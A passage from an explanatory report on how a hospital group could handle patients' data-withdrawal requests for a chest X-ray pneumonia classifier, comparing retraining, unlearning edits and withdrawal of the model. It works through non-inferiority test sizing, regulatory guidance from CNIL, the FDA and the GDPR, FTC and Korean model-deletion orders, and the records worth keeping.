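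If the group chooses a new threshold to correct such a shift, it should use validation images to choose it and then measure sensitivity and specificity on separate test images. Choosing the threshold on the test images would make the classifier look better than it is.

### How many patients does the test need?

A *non-inferiority test* checks that the new classifier is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. For example, if the old classifier has an AUC of 0.90, clinicians might accept a loss of up to 0.02.

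The group runs the original and changed classifiers on the same test patients. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing a changed classifier that is 0.02 worse than the original, and an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of passing one that is just as good.

The size of the test depends on how much an AUC estimate varies by chance. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives its approximate variance:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × h)

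Here A is the AUC, d is the number of diseased patients and h is the number of healthy ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random diseased patients both score higher than one healthy patient, and Q₂ is the chance that one diseased patient scores higher than two healthy ones. The formula estimates them as

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) = 0.818

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) = 0.853

With 400 patients of each kind,

variance = [0.09 + 399 × 0.0082 + 399 × 0.0426] / 160,000 ≈ 0.000127

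The two AUC estimates tend to rise and fall together because both versions read the same X-rays. If an unusually difficult set of patients lowers one estimate, it will probably lower the other too. With a correlation of r = 0.8 between the estimates,

variance of the difference = 2 × (1 − r) × 0.000127 ≈ 0.000051

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 0.0071. A one-sided error of 2.5% corresponds to 1.96 standard errors and 80% power to another 0.84, so the smallest margin the test can handle is

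(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0071 ≈ 0.02

About 400 diseased and 400 healthy patients are enough for the test if the new classifier is truly as good as the old one. The test needs more patients to show that a slightly worse classifier is still acceptable.

| Correlation between the AUC estimates | Patients of each kind, no true loss | Patients of each kind, true loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 355 |
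| 0.8 | 400 | 710 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,770 |

The group should estimate the correlation on its validation images before it decides how many patients to include in the test. A lightly edited classifier will probably agree closely with the old one, while a retrained one may agree less. With 400 patients of each kind and a correlation of 0.8, the new version passes if its measured AUC is no more than about 0.006 below the old one's. If the correlation were 0.5, it would fail even with an identical measured AUC, because the uncertainty alone would exceed the margin.

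If only 1% of scans show the disease, finding 400 diseased patients takes about 40,000 consecutive scans. Those scans also include 39,600 healthy patients, but using all of them only reduces the number of diseased patients needed from 400 to about 336, which still takes 33,600 scans. At a correlation of 0.5, the test would need about 84,000 scans.

The group can avoid reading so many new scans by picking confirmed cases from its archive and adding a random sample of healthy patients. This works for AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is, as long as the chosen cases include the usual mix of mild and severe disease. But the group can't measure calibration directly on this test set. If half the patients in it are ill, a predicted risk of 1% that is accurate in normal use will look far too low.

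A balanced test set can also make false alarms seem less important than they are. If 100 of 10,000 ordinary scans come from diseased patients, a classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of those patients. A drop in specificity from 90% to 89% adds 99 false alarms, more than the number of diseased patients the classifier finds.

The group cannot run this kind of test for the rare form of pneumonia that affects ten of the 60,000 patients, because collecting 400 cases at that rate would take 2.4 million patients. It could instead ask radiologists to review both versions' answers on every case it has, but this would reveal only large changes.

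Small losses from repeated removals can also add up. Suppose each of five quarterly updates lowers the AUC by 0.005. Each might pass when compared with the previous version, but together they would lower the AUC by 0.025, which is more than the margin. This is a good reason to follow the FDA's advice and compare every update with the original version as well as the previous one.

The FDA also asks how makers will prevent bias from reusing the same test images. If the group tried 20 settings of an editing method on its test set and kept the best one, its score might be partly due to luck. The group should choose the settings on validation images and use the test set only for the final version.

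### Scanners, hospitals and small groups

The FDA asks makers to identify high-risk groups and image types that need separate evaluation, and recommends test images from several sites that did not supply the training data. For a chest X-ray classifier, the team might test the model separately on images from portable and fixed machines, each machine manufacturer, children and adults, and each hospital that uses it.

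These checks need more patients than most test sets contain. If 400 diseased and 400 healthy patients are divided equally among five scanner types, each type has 80 diseased and 80 healthy patients. With the same AUC, correlation and power as before, the test can rule out only losses of about 0.045 or more for each type, which is more than twice the overall margin.

The group also can't sensibly require every subgroup to pass a formal test. Even if each of the five scanner types had enough patients for 80% power, an equally good classifier would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five independent tests. With 20 subgroups, the chance would be about 1%.

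A practical solution is to formally test only a few subgroups, chosen by how much harm a loss of diagnostic skill would do and how the removal affected their data. For the rest, the group can set a level of decline that triggers an investigation. If a departing hospital supplied all the training images from one type of scanner, for example, that type should have its own formal test if other hospitals still use it.

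### Same accuracy, different answers

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients. Suppose the old and retrained classifiers each misread 100 of 1,000 X-rays, one per patient. If they share 70 of those errors, each also misreads 30 X-rays that the other reads correctly. Both are 90% accurate, but they give different answers for 60 patients.

Published accuracy figures give a minimum for such disagreements in medical imaging. Chance differences between Chen and Shu's retraining runs typically changed accuracy by up to 0.030. If two runs trained on the same data differ by that much, they must disagree on at least 3% of the images, with one run right and the other wrong. The real share is probably higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figures.

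Falcao and Cordeiro's figures allow a similar calculation for edited and retrained models. The model edited by random labelling missed 35 more cancers and raised 113 fewer false alarms than the retrained model, so the two disagreed on at least 148 of the 2,005 lesions, or 7%. For SalUn-CRA, the version designed to avoid missed cancers, the minimum disagreement was about 36 lesions, or 2%.

A small edit may well change fewer answers than retraining, because it starts from the old weights while retraining usually starts from random ones. These figures can't confirm this because they don't compare either model with the original. An edit that changes very few answers may also have removed very little of the patient's influence, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer editing.

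The hospital group can measure the difference on its own classifier. It would retrain the classifier twice without the patient's data, using different random numbers each time, and count how often the two new versions disagree, to see how many answers change through chance alone. It would then compare the old version with each retrained version and with the edited one, using the same X-rays and each version's own threshold.

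Disagreement also affects the size of a non-inferiority test for sensitivity. If both versions are equally sensitive, the approximate number of diseased patients needed is

7.84 × share of diseased patients whose answer changes / margin²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With a margin of three percentage points, the test needs about 440 diseased patients if 5% of their answers change, and about 870 if 10% change.

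Averaging the probabilities of several retrained classifiers would reduce the random differences, but it would also change the design of the device and so might need review. After a patient withdraws their data, it would be a mistake to reduce the differences by training the new classifier to imitate the old one's answers, because those answers could pass the patient's influence on to the new classifier.

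The FDA asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences. If the group reran 10,000 recent X-rays and 2% of the answers changed, radiologists would have 200 cases to review. The most urgent cases would be those of patients whom the old version cleared and the new one flagged as likely to have pneumonia.

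### Replacing every copy

Once the new version passes, the group has to replace the old one everywhere. It needs a list of every installation, including backup servers and computers that are rarely online, and confirmation from each hospital that it has installed the update and deleted the old weights. The FDA asks whether users will be able to opt out of an update. A hospital that opted out of an update that removes a patient's data would keep a classifier trained on that data, so the group should make the update compulsory or end the hospital's right to use the old version.

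Some copies may be smaller models that the group distilled from the classifier, for example to run on a portable X-ray machine. The patient's six X-rays can still influence a distilled model even if its developers never used them, because it was trained on the old classifier's outputs. The group has to distil it again from the new classifier, using images that exclude the patient's, and then test it separately, since it may have its own threshold and make different errors. Teams that adapted the old classifier to other diseases also have to start again from the new weights and repeat their tests.

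Porter and colleagues recommend release notes that tell clinicians what changed, why, and how it affected performance. The notes should not name the withdrawn patient's hospital or disease. Someone with both versions of the model could use these details to narrow the search for the patient whose data was removed.

### Rolling back without bringing the patient back

The FDA asks whether a plan includes criteria for returning to a previous version, and Porter and colleagues recommend doing so if the new version fails its tests. But after a patient's data has been removed, returning to the old version would undo the removal.

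The group can prepare a different fallback before release. The classifier takes only about four hours to train, so the group could train two versions without the patient's data and test both. If the first had problems in use, hospitals could switch to the second. The second version protects against an unlucky training run, but not against a fault in the data or program that both versions share. If there is a shared fault, hospitals need a way to switch the classifier off and have radiologists read the X-rays without it.

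Switching the classifier off may be unsafe if a hospital relies on it to put urgent scans first. Before release, the group should decide who could authorise a temporary return to the old version, for what reasons and for how long.

The group may also need a locked copy of the old version to investigate past errors. US rules require device makers to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release, though it is unclear whether the old weights count as a record. Any such copy should be unavailable to doctors and to developers training new models.

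### When the withdrawn patient is in the test set

A patient's deletion request may also cover scans in the test set. If the group uses those scans only to measure the finished classifier, they don't affect its weights, so deleting them requires no retraining. But the group can't fairly compare the old version's published AUC with a new AUC from the smaller test set, so it has to test both versions on the remaining patients.

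Removing one patient from the test set can shift the result slightly. Suppose the AUC is 0.900 with 400 diseased patients, and the withdrawn patient had pneumonia but scored below every healthy patient. Without that patient, the AUC rises to 0.900 × 400 / 399, or about 0.902, although the classifier is no better. If ten such patients withdrew, the AUC would rise to about 0.923, an increase larger than the non-inferiority margin. The group should report how many diseased and healthy patients have left the test set, and replace them with similar patients whose data it may use. If the test images belong to an FDA-regulated trial, they have to stay in the study database.

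The same patient should never have scans in both the training and test sets, but this can happen by mistake when hospitals merge collections or remove identifiers. If the withdrawn patient is in both, the old classifier may do unusually well on the patient's test images because it was trained on the patient's other scans. The retrained classifier would lose that advantage and could look worse for this reason alone. Removing the patient from the test set before comparing the classifiers corrects the error, and the group should then search for other patients with scans in both sets.

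## Is unlearning, retraining or neither defensible to a regulator?

Retraining without the patient's data is the easiest option to defend, and for most single withdrawals it can wait until the next scheduled training run. Editing the model is hard to defend as the final response to a withdrawal, because even a developer who documents every step may be unable to show that the patient's data no longer influences it. Taking the model out of use is proportionate mainly when the developer had no right to the training data. When authorities have ordered companies to delete models, it has usually been in such cases.

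### Four ways to respond

When the withdrawn patient's request arrives, the hospital group can retrain the pneumonia classifier immediately, edit it, take it out of use, or delete the six training images and leave the patient out of the next scheduled run.

The best argument for retraining immediately is that the group only has to show that it left out the patient's images, without proving anything about the weights. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure in trained models, quote legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 of the GDPR gives a legal basis for requesting full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. That reason is too broad, since sharded training is also exact and certified removal has proofs for simple models. CNIL, as noted earlier, accepts that a very high cost can justify refusing a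 request.

The main objection to retraining immediately is that the group would have to test and install a new version after every withdrawal.

Editing makes most sense when retraining isn't feasible, as may be the case for a large CT model or for a shared model whose hospitals have since closed. An edit could then reduce the patient's influence within hours, when it would otherwise remain unchanged. But Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a controller who uses an approximate method has to verify the result, and no standard way to do so exists. They add that an edit that harms some groups more than others may conflict with the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy. For the hospital group, editing would bring these problems and save only four hours of computing, because the edited classifier needs the same tests as a retrained one.

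CNIL allows the group to wait for the next scheduled retraining run, which lets it handle several withdrawals at once. But until then, doctors keep using a classifier that the patient's data influenced. If the group has no fixed date for the run, a regulator could reasonably treat the delay as a refusal.

Withdrawing the classifier stops its use immediately. Porter and colleagues think withdrawing a model may be the only defensible remedy when no version can meet the limits set for removal and safety. For one patient among 60,000, withdrawal would usually be excessive because every hospital would lose a tool that helps other patients.

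### What Porter and colleagues recommend

Porter and colleagues give hospitals the most detailed advice on whether to unlearn, retrain or do neither. Their perspective article, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 July 2026, argues for a policy. They collected no data to test it, and they say their matching of removal methods to clinical uses reflects expert judgement.

The default is full retraining for small models, and for high-risk models where it is feasible. Developers who expect frequent or large removals should divide the training data from the start, as in sharded training. Developers who need a strong guarantee should use certified removal if they can. If they can't, they should compensate with stricter tests, fuller documentation and limits agreed in advance.

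Porter and colleagues are more doubtful about approximate methods when a patient has withdrawn consent. They call these methods "risk-reduction tools" and say that withdrawal may require certified removal, full retraining or retirement of the model. Certified removal is still largely experimental for deep networks, so the hospital group's options for its classifier would be retraining or retirement.

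The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, since one lets a hospital make up for a missing guarantee with extra tests and the other doubts that such tests are enough after a withdrawal. They probably differ because the reasons for removing the data differ. Porter and colleagues also discuss removing data because a radiology model learned from poor annotations. The aim there is safer diagnosis, so good diagnostic results are direct evidence of success. After a withdrawal, the same results show only that the edit did not harm diagnostic performance.

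Few hospitals could cite established practice either. According to Porter and colleagues, the clearest examples of unlearning in use are removing particular artists' styles or adult content from image generators and, in research projects, removing one hospital's contribution from a shared imaging model.

Their governance pathway has eight steps. For the withdrawn patient, the hospital group would follow it like this:

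1. *Intake.* Log the request, confirm that the person has the authority to make it and define what it covers.
2. *Impact mapping.* Find every model version and service that learned from the six X-rays.
3. *Containment.* Decide whether doctors can keep using the classifier in the meantime, with or without restrictions.
4. *Approval.* Set the required assurance, the acceptable downtime and the pass marks for the tests.
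5. *Method choice.* Choose how to remove the data and write down why.
6. *Execution.* Lock the old version as a baseline, make the change in a controlled environment and record what was removed.
7. *Validation.* Run the agreed tests, and escalate the case if the new version fails.
8. *Deployment.* Update the register of models, publish release notes, monitor the new version and close the case.

A named person, such as a clinical AI safety lead, and a committee should be responsible for these decisions. Most of the steps are plausible because they resemble how hospitals already manage changes to medical software, but Porter and colleagues report no measurements of their cost or of how often they would catch an incomplete removal.

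A hospital that buys its model depends on the supplier for several of the steps. Porter and colleagues therefore list minimum terms for the purchase:

- a list of the training datasets, with their consent and licence status, linked to each model version
- a register of versions, settings and test reports, with a way to return to an earlier version
- the events that will trigger removal, such as a withdrawal or an expired licence
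- the removal method the supplier will use, and how much assurance it should give
- tests of accuracy, calibration and fairness, and of privacy where feasible
- logs that nobody can alter later, and release notes for clinicians
- deadlines, pass marks and a procedure for disputes or failures.

If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the hospital can't inspect the weights and may have to rely on the supplier's written assurance or technical evidence. A hospital with little bargaining power may not get either. Porter and colleagues suggest shared contract templates and test sets so that smaller or poorer health systems don't get weaker protection.

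### Has any regulator accepted an edited model?

The CNIL, EDPB and ICO guidance discussed earlier neither accepts nor rejects approximate unlearning as a response to an erasure request. CNIL comes closest to taking a position. It describes unlearning as a promising field and mentions influence functions as a possible solution, but it identifies retraining and output filters as the two main techniques today. It also leaves room for other effective methods, so a developer could propose an edit to the model and try to show that it works.

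CNIL's *AI and GDPR*, which announces its recommendations, says that when the regulator must guarantee a right, it will consider the reasonable solutions available to a developer and may allow flexible timelines. This might help a company that edits a large model now and commits to retraining it later, but it is much less useful to a hospital group that could retrain immediately.

Another authority may have taken a position in an individual case, so an organisation that wants to rely on editing a model should ask its own regulator first. The more significant precedents so far involve deleting whole models.

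### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy models and the data behind them. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace the remedy to 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data it had no permission to use that way.

Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, told users it would apply facial recognition only if they switched the feature on. According to the FTC's complaint, announced in January 2021, the company had switched it on automatically for most users, who couldn't turn it off. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and the final order required it to delete the deactivated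 users' photos and the models it had developed with its users' uploads.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC accused it of collecting children's personal information without their parents' permission. Under a settlement that a court approved in March 2022, the company had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. It could keep children's data if their parents later consented. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data, and suggests that model deletion might become a standard term in FTC settlements.

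The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models for a different reason. The FTC accused it of using facial recognition in its shops without reasonable safeguards against false matches. The proposed order, which Mintz (2024) quotes, required Rite Aid to delete photos and videos of customers and any models "derived in whole or in part therefrom".

That wording would be a problem for an edited model, because editing starts from weights that the disputed images helped to set, and the result is arguably still partly derived from them. Retraining from clean starting weights on the remaining images produces a classifier that is not derived from the disputed ones.

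More recent US cases are mixed. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, a location-data company. The FTC had accused it of using location data without verifiable consent and selling information about people's visits to healthcare facilities and places of worship. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the proposed order required the company to delete its historic location data and all data products.

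In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of giving nearly three million users' photos to an unrelated company in breach of its own privacy policy. The announced terms prohibit OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but include no requirement to delete data or models. The recipient, Clarifai, is an AI company that obtained the photos in 2014 to train facial recognition. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and later told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on it. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

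The FTC may order companies to delete data and algorithms less often in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as calling such deletion one of "the more extreme measures". A legal review of 2025 on Mondaq describes waning interest at the FTC in the use of personal information for model training.

Other countries have similar powers. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored whether customers were likely to have enough money for their purchases (PIPC, 2025). Another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied its users' data for the model without their consent. Kakao Pay challenged its own penalty and lost in June 2026. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that the Seoul court found that users had agreed to identity checks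 and billing, not to the transfer of their data or its use for scoring. The court did not rule on the order against Alipay, but its reasoning would worry a hospital that treated consent to an X-ray as consent to train a model.

In each of these cases, the authorities acted because a company had collected, shared or used many people's data improperly, and deleting the model took away what the company had gained. None of the cases began with a person who gave valid consent and later withdrew it. A hospital that trained a classifier lawfully has no improper gain to take away, even if a patient later withdraws consent.

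The closest case is the FTC's complaint against Everalbum, which promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them. The FTC treated this as deception. A US company that promises to remove patients' influence from its models but only deletes their files could face a similar accusation.

### An ordinary patient withdraws

If a patient's six chest X-rays are routine, the hospital group should delete the training copies and leave the patient out of the next scheduled training run. In Europe and Britain, this is a sound response even if the classifier contains the patient's personal data, as long as the run falls within the legal deadline. In the United States and Australia, the patient usually has no right to a changed model, so this does more than the law requires.

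Retraining every quarter may be slightly too slow to meet even the GDPR's extended deadline of three months, or about 13 weeks. If the group retrains every 13 weeks and needs three more weeks to test and install each version, a patient who requests removal just after training starts waits 16 weeks. Retraining every eight weeks would cut the longest wait to 11 weeks, but the group would still have to justify the extension.

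Medical device law also favours retraining on a regular schedule, because a change plan can cover it. Editing the model after every removal request would produce a series of slightly different devices, each needing its own tests.

The most useful records are the date of the request, the lists of training images before and after removal, and the reply to the patient. CNIL recommends that an organisation tell people whether it has interpreted their request as covering the training data, the model or both. This matters most when the patient's images are gone from the training set but the classifier hasn't yet changed.

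### A highly exposed patient with a rare disease withdraws

Suppose instead that the patient is one of the ten with a rare form of pneumonia, and that an earlier audit measured an attack AUC of 0.96 for this patient. The group should retrain immediately. CNIL weighs risk against cost, and here the risk is unusually high and the computing costs about $12. Editing would be a poor substitute because it is least reliable for rare cases and could worsen the classifier's predictions for the other nine patients with the disease.

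The audit result also weakens the group's other defences. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that controllers could use the difficulty of finding a person's data in a model as a loophole for refusing requests. This group has measured a strong trace of the patient, so it could hardly make that argument or claim that the classifier is anonymous. Until the new version is ready, the group should stop distributing the weights and consider showing doctors broad categories instead of exact probabilities.

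Under device law, the group's difficulty is that the new version has lost an example of the rare disease. If radiologists find the new version clearly worse than the old one on the available cases, and the group can't find replacement scans, it could warn doctors not to rely on the classifier for this disease, although changing the instructions might need a regulator's review. The file should contain the audit result, the reasons for acting quickly, the radiologists' comparison and any decision to keep the old version running for a limited time. Very few people should have access to the file, because it identifies a patient with a rare disease and shows that the patient is easy to detect.

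### A hospital leaves the collaboration

The hospital group should first read the collaboration agreement. The GDPR gives the right to erasure to individuals, so a hospital that leaves for commercial reasons may have no claim under Article 17 to have its data's influence on the model removed. The agreement may promise removal, allow the partners to keep the model or not cover the question. If some of the departing hospital's patients also withdraw, the partners have to answer those patients' requests separately.

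If the agreement requires removal, retraining with the remaining hospitals is the strongest option. Editing the existing model is also easiest to justify here, because full retraining may need months of coordination. Chen and Shu simulated one hospital leaving, then attacked the edited models with a per-image test calibrated against retrained models. A score of 0.5 means no detectable trace. On three of four image collections, every method they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.51. On the fourth, which contained blood cells, four of the eight methods scored between 0.55 and 0.57, although a simpler attack had found almost nothing.

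An edit could therefore be a reasonable interim measure on some data, but the blood cell result shows why the partners would have to test it on their own data. Porter and colleagues cite an experiment on outlining the prostate in which the model kept much of its performance on the departed hospital's scans after simple further training, but performed substantially worse on them after full retraining.

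Device law may matter more than privacy law in this case, because losing most examples of a disease or scanner type could require a regulator's review before release. The partners should keep the agreement, a count of each hospital's images by disease and scanner, and a record of which partners can still take part in training. If they choose to edit the model rather than retrain it, they will need that last record to show that retraining was impractical.

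### The whole dataset was taken without permission

If the hospital group had no right to any of the 200,000 images, it should take the classifier out of use. It would have no retain set to retrain on, and an edit can't remove the influence of everything a model learned. Waiting for a scheduled run would prolong the unlawful use. The FTC's orders and South Korea's order against Alipay support this, and the EDPB says European authorities may order a model erased when lesser measures aren't enough.

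The group might keep some of its data by asking patients for permission afterwards, as the Kurbo settlement allowed with parents. It would then train a new classifier on the images of patients who agreed. If only one source of images lacked permission, the group could normally delete those images and retrain on the rest.

Withdrawing the classifier suddenly can be unsafe for hospitals that depend on it, so the group should agree a timetable with its privacy and device regulators and arrange for radiologists to take over. A replacement trained on entirely new data would probably need a full device review. The group should keep evidence of how it obtained each set of images, when it discovered the problem and when each hospital stopped using the model. It should also be ready to certify the deletion, as Clarifai did.

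### Records worth keeping

Whichever course the hospital group chooses, its defence will depend mostly on records that it has to create before anyone withdraws.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The request, its date and the reply | The group met the deadline and explained what would change |
| The source, consent terms and legal basis of each dataset | Whether the patient has a right to removal |
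| A list of training images by patient code, for each version | The six X-rays are in the old list and missing from the new one |
| The program, settings, starting weights and training log | An auditor could repeat the run |
| The reasons for the chosen course, with actual costs and times | A delay or refusal was proportionate |
| Test results, with the limits set beforehand | The new version was safe to release |
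| Results of any attack tests, with their limits | The group looked for remaining traces |
| Every installation, recipient and adapted model | The update reached all known copies |
| Deletion dates for images, old weights and temporary files | The group kept nothing longer than it had to |

Some of these records create their own privacy problem. Porter and colleagues want logs that nobody can alter, but a permanent log that names the withdrawn patient would preserve the connection the patient wanted to end. The group can instead log a random code, store its key separately and set a date for destroying the key. If the patient supplies an X-ray to help the group find the training copies, CNIL says the group may use it only to handle the request.

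CNIL doesn't require developers to keep patients' identities, but it expects a developer who reuses a medical dataset for imaging AI to record where the data came from and, where possible, how to contact the source. A hospital could then at least pass on a patient's request, even if the developer can't identify the patient.

The list of recipients is the hardest record to complete, because other teams may adapt a model and pass it on without telling the developer. Grasshoff and colleagues call these untraceable models "models in the dark". If the group offers its classifier only as an online service, it has to replace only one copy. If it sends the weights to known hospitals, the GDPR requires it to inform them of the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, it has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers,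 but it will almost certainly not reach them all.
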